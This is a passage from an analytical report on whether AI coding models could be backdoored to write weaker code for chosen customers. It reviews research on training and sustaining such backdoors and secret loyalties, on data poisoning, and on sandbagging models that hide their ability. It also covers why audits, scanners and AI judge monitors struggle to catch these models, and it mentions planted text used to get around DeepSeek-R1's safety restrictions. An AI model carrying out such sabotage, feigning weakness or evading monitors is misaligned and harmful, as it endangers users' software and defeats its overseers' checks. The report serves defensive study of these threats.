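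### The price of sparing everyone else

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which an odd trigger sentence made the 7-billion-parameter model reply with a fixed sentence of praise. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, but at around that point the model also gave the reply to as many as 21% of prompts without the trigger. That rate fell to 1% only after about 16,000 examples. Making even a crude backdoor precise therefore took well over ten times as much training as making it work.

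The same problem appeared in the full loyalty experiment. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained without examples of when to hold back was slightly more likely to activate when it should, but it behaved normally in only 78% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and 81% of those with the wrong politician.

Even a small misfire rate matters to a saboteur, because most users are not targets. Suppose a coding model gets one request in 1,000 from a targeted customer, and it sabotages 70% of those requests and, by mistake, 2% of all the others. Out of a million requests, it sabotages 700 programs for targets and about 20,000 for everyone else, so nearly 97% of the sabotaged programs go to people the attacker didn't mean to harm. The real rate for ordinary users might be well below 2%, since Lamerton and Roger measured misfires on conversations designed to resemble the trigger.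 But even at 0.1%, the model would sabotage more programs for bystanders than for targets.

### Surviving the next round of training

Companies often train open models further for their own products. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied whether a backdoor in three Qwen coding models would survive this further training. When a backdoored model working as a coding agent read a certain comment in the code, it tried to send a file of secret credentials to an attacker. At first the backdoor worked in every test.

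The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting customer might, first to imitate successful work on software tasks and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They repeated the process with backdoors they had strengthened beforehand. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Parameters | Simple backdoor after imitation | Simple backdoor after reinforcement | Strengthened backdoor after imitation | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement |
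|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Training by imitation removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely affected what was left. Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so the changes of one or two points between the two stages are too small to be meaningful. An attacker who planned ahead kept far more of the backdoor, even without access to the customer's training data.

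An attack that works 7% of the time may still be worthwhile for a thief, because one stolen password can be enough, but a saboteur who relies on flawed code would be left with a modest gap. If a model at first wrote a planted flaw for every targeted customer and later did so only 7% of the time, the remaining gap would be close in size to CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet. A small gap could therefore have started as a larger one, though nothing indicates that this happened to DeepSeek-R1.

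A defender can do more than ordinary training to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues considered a company that suspects its model has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The company implants a second backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the first will disappear too. In 115 experiments, implanting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, and training the model to ignore the second removed the original in almost all the remaining cases. When the attacker had implanted several backdoors together, implanting the company's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues did not test backdoors that an attacker had strengthened in advance, like the ones Zhan and colleagues studied.

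### Keeping the model good at its job

A saboteur also needs customers to want the model, so it must still perform well in ordinary use. Some experiments did little harm to ordinary performance. Schuster and colleagues' targeted attacks lowered the GPT-2 tool's general accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the researchers retrained the tool directly, and not at all when they only added files to its training data. Lamerton and Roger found that their loyal models' answers to ordinary users were statistically very close to those of the original models.

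The results for the most capable coding model are much worse. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software repair test before tampering, 6.7% with the simple backdoor, and 5.3% with the strengthened one. Few customers would choose a model that could no longer solve more than four-fifths of the problems it used to solve. The paper says the strengthened backdoor preserves performance, but this is true only in comparison with the simple backdoor.

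The model may have lost ability because the ordinary examples were a poor match for a model this strong, rather than because of the malicious examples, since the clean training that followed didn't restore what was lost. A saboteur with better data might avoid the loss. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone can implant a durable backdoor in a good coding model so that it remains good at coding.

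### Developers, insiders and outsiders

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who controls all of a model's training from one who can only plant documents on the web. An insider who works on post-training falls between the two. The attacker's level of access affects the resources an attack requires more than the model's size does.

| Attacker | Can control | Cannot control |
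|---|---|---|
| The developer | All training data, the order of training and the final weights | What customers do to an open model after its release |
| An insider in post-training | Some of the examples that shape the model's answers | Other people's filters, and any later training |
| An outsider | Text or code on public websites | Whether the developer uses it, and everything that happens afterwards |

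A developer can train a model, measure how much worse its output is for the target than for everyone else, and repeat until only the target is affected. It can also add the sabotage last, so that none of its own later training weakens the behavior. The computing costs in these experiments would be trivial for a company that builds large models. A developer that runs the model on its own servers might not need to train the sabotage into it at all. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that tampering with a system prompt could avoid the need for poisoned data. A hidden instruction to write weaker code for certain customers would be a simple example. It would not work on customers who download the weights and write their own system prompt.

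Someone who downloads an open model, tampers with it and publishes the result has almost the same technical control as its developer. Persuading the intended victims to use that copy is harder.

An insider works with fewer examples, each of which carries more weight. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples was what mattered in post-training too. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on an attack against a Llama model, so a large training set is poor protection against a dishonest employee. The insider might also be a contractor, since companies often buy such examples from outside. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers have studied how practical such infiltration is less than they have studied attacks through the public web. The insider's difficulty is supplying enough examples. One person could perhaps slip in the few hundred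 that a crude backdoor may need, but a habit as subtle as Lamerton and Roger's took tens of thousands.

Outsiders can publish plenty of text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. That is well over 1,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of their largest models. In at least one real case, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1, and could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

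That case shows that planted text can reach a commercial model and affect it. But the researcher wanted a phrase that would unlock the model for anyone who used it, so it didn't matter who else was affected. An outsider who wants to weaken code for one customer must avoid leaks like the ones Schuster and colleagues saw, and can't correct them before the model's release. The planted behavior must then survive whatever post-training the developer chooses. An outsider's attack is therefore the least likely to achieve selective degradation as planned, though it is the easiest to attempt.

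### Whether a loyalty costs more than a reflex

The forum essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a general loyalty should need much more poisoned data than a fixed association. A loyal model must understand its principal's interests well enough to pursue them in situations that never came up in training, whereas a model with a simple backdoor only has to learn that one thing follows another. If this is right, the larger amount of poisoned data gives developers a better chance of catching it.

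A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, arguing that models have already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a person secretly loyal to it would behave, so nobody has to teach them this. A short prompt telling a model to be loyal would be enough to show it. The commenter also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model on harmless details of Adolf Hitler's life, without using his name. The model then answered as Hitler when a certain formatting cue was present, and normally otherwise. So training might only have to link a cue to a character the model can already play.

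The essayist conceded the point about knowledge but kept the conclusion, arguing that the hard part is getting a model to pursue someone's interests persistently and strategically, and that playing a familiar character for a few answers is much easier. Both sides agreed that someone should run the experiment.

Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train a fixed backdoor and about 60,000 to train a narrow loyalty, a difference they attribute to the complexity of the behaviour. The loyalty did have a subtler trigger and more varied answers, but training it also meant overcoming the model's training against encouraging violence, whereas the fixed backdoor produced only a harmless sentence. Some of the extra data may have gone into breaking down that resistance. A fairer test would pair the subtle trigger with a harmless response, and the simple trigger with incitement.

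Training a model to sabotage code probably takes relatively few examples, because the cue can be as simple as a name and models readily write insecure programs without being trained to. The task is harder than producing a fixed sentence, though, because the flaws have to vary from program to program. None of these experiments trained a current coding model to write slightly weaker code for one customer, so the number of examples needed is unknown.

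The commenter's argument would matter even to a saboteur who has no interest in loyalty. If a model has already learned which organisations resemble each other, an attacker may not have to list every victim. Lamerton and Roger's results hint at this. The model that never learned when to hold back also tended to act loyally towards politicians with similar politics to the chosen one, as if it were loyal to the whole group. A coding model trained to write weak programs for three American weapons makers might do the same for a fourth that never appeared in its training data. Researchers could check this by training a model on some of the names and testing it on the rest.

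## How hard it is to notice

Selective degradation is hard to notice because each flaw looks like an ordinary mistake that models make for everyone. Booz Allen found many exploitable flaws in the code the Chinese models wrote, but no backdoors, which would have pointed to a saboteur. Somebody has to compare many answers to see a gap in quality between users or topics.

### What one bad program shows

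Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time for most customers and 27.2% of the time for one of them, the rates CrowdStrike reported for its Tibet prompt. Vulnerable code is then only 1.4 times as likely for that customer. If the customer thought there was a 1% chance that the model treated it worse, finding one flaw should raise its estimate to about 1.4%.

Checking ten programs does little to show whether the gap is real. At least three of the ten would be vulnerable 54% of the time if it were real, and 29% of the time if it weren't. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary a good deal. Booz Allen saw one model refuse a prompt on one run and write poor code for it on another.

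### Running a matched-pair test

The tester chooses a fixed set of tasks, then copies each prompt and changes only the cue. This is hard to do, because other changes to a prompt can also affect the security of the code. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), all ten models wrote more vulnerable code as the prompts became less carefully written. The rate of one type of flaw, poor error handling, rose from 23% with the best prompts to 59% with the worst. If the prompt that names the customer is also slightly vaguer, the vagueness alone may explain any difference in the results.

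*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether models write less secure code for industries such as defence and nuclear power. It gave seven models nine tasks for each of eight industries and repeated every prompt five times. The industry prompts read like real requests from engineers, but they left out the worked example that every neutral prompt contained, and three of the nine asked for a somewhat different operation. Any difference in security could therefore have come from these changes rather than from the industry. *SecDrift* also included a stricter set of prompts that changed only the vocabulary, for example from "database" to "patient DB". With the stricter set, scanners flagged 13.2% of the programs, compared with 14.0% for the neutral prompts, a difference well within chance.

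Next, the tester sends every prompt many times. But adding tasks is better than repeating a few, because some tasks can't reveal a gap. In *SecDrift*, six tasks produced none of the 515 flagged programs and one produced 410. Scanners flagged that task's program in every neutral run, so no cue could have made its result worse.

Before grading, the tester should remove the customer's name from comments and page titles and shuffle the programs, so that the grader can't tell which version of the prompt produced each one. The tester should count refusals separately, then compare the two vulnerability rates, preferably task by task.

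Including cues that shouldn't matter also helps. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran wrote prompts for online shops and online courses in the same style as their prompts for eight critical industries. The rate was 10.5% for the shops and courses and 11.4% for the critical industries, so nothing suggested that critical industries got special treatment.

Finally, the tester corrects for the number of cues. With eight industries, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.625%. None of the eight differences was significant even at 5%.

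Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran conclude that the industry makes no meaningful difference, but their test could reliably detect only a change of about 9 points. It also pooled results from the six models that produced code, with at most 45 programs per model for each industry. If one model had a 9-point gap and the others had none, the pooled gap would be about 1.5 points. The study is good evidence against a large effect common to all the models, but it could easily have missed a gap in one of them.

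### Scoring the programs

A static scanner reads a program without running it and flags patterns that match its rules. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that scanners are cheap, give the same result every time and can examine parts of a program that no test reaches. But according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), pattern-based rules can't detect a missing authorisation check. Such a scanner would probably miss the flaw in the tenants' union's website that lets any visitor open the membership list.

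*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular scanners with human reviewers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers found that 39% of the programs contained the flaw that the task was designed to test for. The scanner Semgrep caught only 54% of these vulnerable programs, but false alarms brought the total it flagged to 40% of all programs, close to the reviewers' figure. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs.

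As with CrowdStrike's AI judge, such errors shrink the measured gap. If the errors don't depend on the cue, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of vulnerable programs the scanner flags and the share of sound programs it flags. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that Semgrep flagged about 32% of the sound programs and CodeQL about 11%. With either scanner, a true gap of 8.2 points would appear as slightly less than 2 points.

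Other studies also found many flaws in code that scanners had passed. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran manually checked 90 programs from the six tasks in which their scanners had flagged nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had an AI model look for weaknesses in 654 programs that two scanners had passed, then ran attacks to test the weaknesses it suspected. They confirmed or partly confirmed exploitable flaws in 95 programs (14.5%). Their programs came from collections chosen for security problems, so the share in ordinary code may be lower.

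An AI judge can read many programming languages and take a program's purpose into account. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small model trained to judge code did much better than two scanners, including on 142 programs that people had labelled. But *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* warns that AI judges' verdicts vary widely with instructions and surrounding context.

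The most direct method is to run the program and attack it, as Hirundo did. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because scanners raise false alarms and miss entire classes of flaws. Security experts wrote attacks for 28 kinds of web application and refined them on programs written by people and by AI. Some attacks use only the application's public interface, while others examine what the application leaves behind, such as a database with badly protected passwords.

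A successful attack proves that an application is insecure, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is secure, because BaxBench tests for an average of 3.3 types of weakness per application and may leave parts of the program untested. Someone also has to write new attacks for each new kind of application, so a customer can't simply run the benchmark on its own software. Where suitable attacks exist, though, they are the best way to measure a gap.

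### How many answers it takes

The number of responses needed in each condition is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of responses with the cue, and the tester also needs the same number without it. The baseline vulnerability rate is p₁, and the rate with the cue is p₂. The value of z₁ depends on how often the tester will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, the probability of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

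Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 responses in each condition, since 2.80² × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410. Testing 120 cues lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/120, which raises z₁ to about 3.53 and the number of responses to about 1,000 in each condition.

The table also shows what happens if the tester relies on a scanner with CodeQL's error rates, and what it would take to find a gap of only 2 points.

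| True rates | Scoring | Responses per condition, one cue | Responses per condition, 120 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | No errors | 410 | 1,000 |
| 19% and 27.2% | CodeQL's error rates | 5,800 | 14,100 |
| 19% and 21% | No errors | 6,300 | 15,300 |

CrowdStrike had 250 responses per configuration. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would detect the gap about 59% of the time, or about 9% of the time after a strict correction for 120 cues. So the fact that the gap isn't significant after that correction is weak evidence that it isn't real.

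An evaluator who wanted 1,000 responses for each of CrowdStrike's 121 configurations would need 121,000 programs per model, four times as many as CrowdStrike used. A plan that needs fewer responses is to run a test of CrowdStrike's size, pick the five cues with the highest rates and test only those again on new responses. The second round has to correct for only five comparisons, so about 610 responses per condition are enough. If one cue had a gap of 8.2 points and the others had none, that cue would be among the five about nine times in ten. Neither plan would help much in detecting a gap of 2 points, which takes thousands of responses even when the evaluator already knows the cue.

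A single customer sees only its own programs, so it has no baseline. It can't use CrowdStrike's baseline because the vulnerability rate depends on the tasks. It could make its own by resending old requests without its name and removing project names and email addresses from the files, but it would need about 820 programs in total and a reliable way to score them.

A bank that sends thousands of requests a month could do this, but a tenants' union that needs one website can't. The union would do better to pay somebody to look for flaws in the website, which protects its members whether or not there is a gap in quality. A security firm that reviews code for hundreds of clients might be the first to notice a pattern, although differences in what those clients ask models to write could also explain it.

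### Guessing the cue

These sample sizes apply only if the evaluator has included the right cue. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that defenders have an advantage against secret loyalties because they can list the plausible principals, since only so many governments, companies and powerful individuals could have had a model trained to serve them. Checking each one takes a lot of work, because an auditor has to watch how the model behaves in many situations, whereas anyone who guesses a backdoor's trigger can enter it and look at the output. The essay acknowledges that checking a list of principals may not work if the loyalty stays inactive until the model sees a password, because the auditor might never find the password.

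The list is less helpful against selective degradation, because the cue identifies the victim, not the principal. An evaluator who suspects Chinese intelligence still has to decide whether to test weapons makers, power companies or Uyghur organisations, and each of these groups has thousands of possible members. A model might also react to a product's name, an address or a combination of details. A hundred single cues form 4,950 pairs. Testing every cue and pair for a gap as large as CrowdStrike's, with the strict correction, would require about 1,450 programs each, or more than seven million in total.

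The evaluator doesn't always have to guess the exact name. If a backdoor affects every American weapons maker, a test that names any one of them should reveal it. Imprecise training can also spread the behaviour to similar names, as it did with the politicians in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The hardest backdoor to find would affect only one obscure customer, but that customer can test for it using its own name.

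### Audits of models with a known loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's knowledge matters by giving the auditors of their three loyal models five levels of information. The models encouraged extremists who supported a certain politician.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports two kinds of audit. One used hand-written prompts that asked about the loyalty or tried to draw it out, and collected 150 answers per model at each level. In the other, an AI agent called Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The table gives the paper's results as a range across the three models.

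| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can be secretly loyal | 0% | No clear difference |
| Which kind of user activates the loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 3.3% to 6.0% | No clear difference |
| Both | 4.7% to 16.7% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% |

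Auditors did better when they knew the politician's name, but not when they knew only which users activated the loyalty. The figures at the fourth level are low, but they are percentages of answers, not of audits. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.3% is five of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty, and an auditor who recognised even one would have had a good lead.

Recognising a secret loyalty is difficult, though, because models also invent them when asked leading questions. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, but only 71 matched the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger had trained. A real auditor wouldn't know the true answer. In Petri's conversations at the highest level, the smallest model looked loyal 70% of the time before loyalty training and 40% afterwards.

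Comparisons worked better than single answers here too. Lamerton and Roger repeated the hand-written audit of the 7-billion-parameter model at the highest level, replacing the right politician's name with four others. Answers revealed a loyalty in 18% of 50 cases with the right name, and appeared to in 4% to 8% with the others. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test every combination of politician and user this way. With 50 politicians and 20 kinds of user, 20 conversations per combination would total 20,000. They consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately broad list, and recommend starting with the most likely suspects.

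These audits mostly tried to get a model to talk about its loyalty or act on it in conversation. A coding model that has only learned to write worse programs for one customer may have no such loyalty to detect, so an auditor would learn more by comparing the programs it writes for different customers.

Inspecting the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three. These counts are small, but one poisoned example is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger conclude that developers will probably need to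 monitor training data and examine models' internal workings as well as test their answers.

### When sabotage is rare

A company could try to avoid all this by having an AI judge check each program as the model writes it. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested how well AI judges find individual answers with a hidden purpose. The researchers set up two small models to misbehave on chosen topics in ten ways, such as promoting a brand of car or spreading disinformation. In the case closest to selective degradation, a model wrote vulnerable code in Python and ordinary code in other languages.

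OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as a judge, missed an average of 12% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones when it was told which kind of misbehaviour to look for. Without that information, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. The newer GPT-5.4, also without it, wrongly flagged 10% but missed 27%. Srivastav and colleagues regard these as favourable conditions for detection, because the misbehaviour was obvious and half of the answers contained it.

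In real use, sabotaged answers would be much rarer. The share of flagged answers that are really bad is called precision, and it depends on how common bad answers are:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of all answers that are bad, r is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f is the share of good answers that it flags.

When GPT-4.1 was looking specifically for unsafe code, it flagged 94% of the unsafe programs (r = 0.94) and 34% of the safe ones (f = 0.34). Suppose that a model writes 100,000 programs and sabotages one in 1,000. A judge with these rates would flag 94 of the 100 sabotaged programs, along with about 34,000 of the other 99,900. About one flagged program in 360 would be sabotaged. For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall below about 0.1%.

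Many of those 34,000 flags might still be useful. Srivastav and colleagues counted a program as good if they hadn't made the model sabotage it, even if it contained an ordinary mistake, so a judge could correctly flag an insecure program that nobody had sabotaged. The people who checked a sample of the labels also agreed less about unsafe code than about any of the other nine categories. The customer should fix a real flaw whatever its origin, but the flag is almost no evidence of sabotage.

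A matched-pair test largely avoids this problem. The tester decides how many prompts contain the cue, so answers to such prompts aren't rare, and false alarms that are equally common with and without the cue cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. However, the tester must already suspect the right cue.

Inspecting training data is also less effective when poisoned documents are rare. In Lamerton and Roger's three samples, Claude Haiku gave its highest rating to about 2% of the ordinary conversations and roughly 40% of the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their largest models' training data. At the same error rates, an inspector would have to review about 30,000 false alarms for each poisoned document found. Inspection is more promising for post-training data because there is much less of it.

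Poisoned code may also be harder to spot than encouragement to violence, because so much ordinary code is vulnerable. A developer could instead check whether programs that mention a certain customer are vulnerable unusually often. But even a thorough inspection might not be enough. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which a model acquired a fondness for the United Kingdom from data that no longer contained any obvious reference to the country. An AI inspector that had been told how the attack worked failed to prevent it. A habit of sabotage is much more complex than a fondness for a country, and nobody has shown that it can spread in this way.

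### Reasoning traces and weights

Reasoning traces can show a reaction to the customer that doesn't appear in the answer, as some did in Booz Allen's test. But not every developer provides these traces, and Booz Allen had none for Claude.

If a reasoning trace contained a plan to leave out a login check because of who the customer was, that would be strong evidence of selective degradation. A harmless trace is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model that has learned a direct link between a name and worse code may never write anything about it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* about their test models, which they had trained to underperform without reasoning about it in writing.

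Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings. Anyone can do this with DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-Coder, whose weights are public, but only the developer can do it with a closed model. One established method looks for an unusually small change to the input that pushes a model toward a particular output, because a trigger often makes such a change possible. According to the essay on secret loyalty, this method is likely to work poorly against a loyalty, which has no fixed trigger. Selective degradation does have a trigger, so the method should suit it better in that respect. But the method was designed for models that choose from a list of labels, and a model that writes a different flawed program each time has no single output to search for.

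Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which probes detected sleeper agents, and expect such methods to do better than questioning the model.

In a blind test at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. Probes gave useful signals but also raised false alarms on normal models, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. The test involved only five models and one team of investigators, so it can't establish how often such methods fail in general.

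The same test suggests that a hidden weakness may be easier to remove than to find. After training on a single correct answer, the underperforming models recovered their full ability on that kind of question. Some normal models improved too, so improvement didn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. A customer who runs an open model could try similar training with secure programs that mention the customer's name. But Taylor and colleagues used questions with clear right answers, and a single example may not be enough to teach a model to write secure code in every kind of program.

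## How much damage it could do

A gap in quality hurts someone only if a cue reaches the model, the model writes a flaw it would otherwise have avoided, reviewers miss the flaw, the program goes into use, and an attacker finds and exploits the flaw. The tests of Chinese models measured the second of these steps and a little of the third.

Some degraded programs never go into use. DeepSeek-R1's invalid PHP and MiniMax's missile program would have failed the first time anyone ran them. Other programs are prototypes that developers throw away, or tools on internal networks that outsiders can't easily reach. There are no good public figures on how much of the code from Chinese models is used to protect customers' data or run machinery.

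### How a model learns whom it works for

Olejnik doubted that a government employee would tell a coding model about working for the FBI. But Heim pointed out to Fox News that the employee may not need to. A coding agent reads a project's existing files before changing them, and these often open with a licence header, a few lines naming the company or agency that owns the code. The model receives the header with the rest of the file, so the header could trigger worse code even if no request names the owner.

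Besides licence headers, an agent may read identifying text in the record of past changes (which includes email addresses), in internal server names, and in what visitors see on a page. If the tenants' union asks an agent to repair its website, the union's name is probably in the title. Schuster and colleagues' completion tool already recognised its target projects by recurring text of this kind.

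Deleting names may not be enough either, because the clues in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario include comment conventions typical of American programmers. They also describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, such as signs of American code and a particular company's name. Developers who tested the model on ordinary American code would not see it misbehave.

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo put the customer's identity in the prompt, usually as a short phrase. A licence header might have less effect because it is one passage among thousands of lines, or more effect because it may appear at the top of every file. To find out, a tester could give an agent two copies of a project that differ only in the header and ask for the same new feature in each.

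### Chinese models inside American products

The cue also has to reach a model that reacts to it. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Luria adds that 70% of newly fine-tuned models are based on Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an engineer may try a model once and delete it, and a single copy can serve millions of customers.

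According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures.

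Customers may not know which model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. TechSpot's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value* describes a similar case at Cognition, another American company. When users asked Cognition's coding tool what it was based on, its answers indicated a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu said this might be right, and Cognition did not comment.

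These examples show wide use, but they don't closely match the cases where tests found gaps. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, not for writing software. Composer 2 comes from Moonshot's Kimi family, and Luria reports that DoorDash uses Kimi for code. Kimi was the only Chinese model that showed no gap for the US government in Booz Allen's test. Qwen3-Coder had the largest gap. Help Net Security reports that it is available in several widely used programming tools, but nobody has published how much code it writes for American customers.

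### Ten thousand components

Suppose a model writes 10,000 program components for customers whose identity or topic triggers worse output, and flaws occur at the rates CrowdStrike published for its Tibet prompt. At the baseline rate of 19%, 1,900 components would be flawed. At 27.2%, 2,720 would be, so the degradation adds 820 flawed components. If review catches 80% of all flawed components, 380 of the ordinary ones and 164 of the added ones remain.

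The customers now have 544 flawed components instead of 380, which is a real loss. But ordinary poor quality still accounts for 70% of the flawed components, and raising the share of flaws that review catches from 80% to 86% would cancel the effect of the gap. The estimate also assumes that every component comes with the cue. If only one in 20 did, the gap would add 41 flaws before review and about eight after it.

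A saboteur's flaws might differ from ordinary ones in more than number. The harm from the added flaws, relative to the harm from ordinary flaws, is

R = (g / b) × (m₁ / m₀) × (u₁ / u₀) × (d₁ / d₀)

where b is the baseline vulnerability rate and g is the gap. The share of flaws that review misses is m, the share of the remaining flaws that attackers use is u, and the average damage from each one they use is d. The subscript 1 refers to added flaws and 0 to ordinary ones. If the two kinds are alike in every respect, R is 8.2 / 19, or 0.43, however good or bad the review is.

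The variable d accounts for severity. A missing login check that exposes every member's address does far more damage than an error message that reveals a software version. If the added flaws were five times as damaging on average, R would be about 2.2, and the gap would matter more than everything that goes wrong anyway. The existing tests give little idea of the right figure because most published rates record only whether a component is vulnerable, although the flaws on the Uyghur websites in CrowdStrike's tests were unusually serious.

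A rough starting point for u is the share of publicly recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that this share had stayed near 1.4%, according to the security firm VulnCheck. The table applies this share to the example, then changes the assumptions about the added flaws.

| Assumption about the added flaws | Ordinary flaws used | Added flaws used |
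|---|---|---|
| Like ordinary flaws | 5 | 2 |
| Review catches only 20% of them | 5 | 9 |
| The attacker knows them in advance and uses half | 5 | 82 |
| Both | 5 | 328 |

Knowing in advance where the flaws are changes the result much more than the size of the gap does. An attacker with this knowledge can also save up flaws and use many on the same day, as Chinese intelligence does in Banerjee and Aarne's story. Accidental flaws are usually found one at a time, which gives defenders a chance to repair each system before the next one fails. Even so, the damage would be far less than the seizure of power that Davidson and Banerjee fear from capable loyal models.

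Counting flaws can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one. In the example, 3.8% of components have a flaw after review without the gap, and 5.4% with it. If flaws occur independently, a system of 20 such components has at least one flaw 54% of the time without the gap and 67% of the time with it. For a system of 100 components, the figures are 98% and more than 99%. A large organisation that relies on this code is almost certain to have a flaw even without the gap, so the gap mainly helps an attacker find one sooner.

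### Flaws that anyone can use

A saboteur who makes a model write random flaws into software doesn't control who exploits them. A criminal gang can take advantage of a missing login check as easily as a Chinese intelligence officer can, and may alert the victim by doing so. The flawed software may also spread to the saboteur's own country. The saboteur still has to find the flawed programs, because changing a model's weights doesn't reveal where they are running.

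Attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities. Clubic counted more than 100,000 recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. If attackers exploited 1.4% of them, that would be about 1,400. But if that share hasn't changed since 2025, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also more than doubled.

These records mostly cover widely used products. A flaw in the tenants' union's website would probably never be recorded, so the 1.4% figure may be far off for software written for a single customer. Fewer strangers would look for flaws in the union's site, but the landlord might pay someone to look, and no supplier would send the union a fix.

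AI has made such a search easier for both sides. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) report that an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself. The committees also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

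Defenders have similar tools, but repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

If any attacker can find most of the flaws in a program within an afternoon, every flaw becomes more dangerous, including the ordinary ones, but knowing them beforehand gives a saboteur less of an advantage. Open weights reduce that advantage further, because anyone can download Qwen3-Coder, ask it for the same administrator's console a thousand times and learn which mistakes it tends to make. To keep an advantage, a saboteur would need a flaw that others can't recognise or can't use, such as one that requires a secret key only the saboteur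 holds. Training a model to write such a flaw is harder than training it to leave out a check.

### The example of Crypto AG

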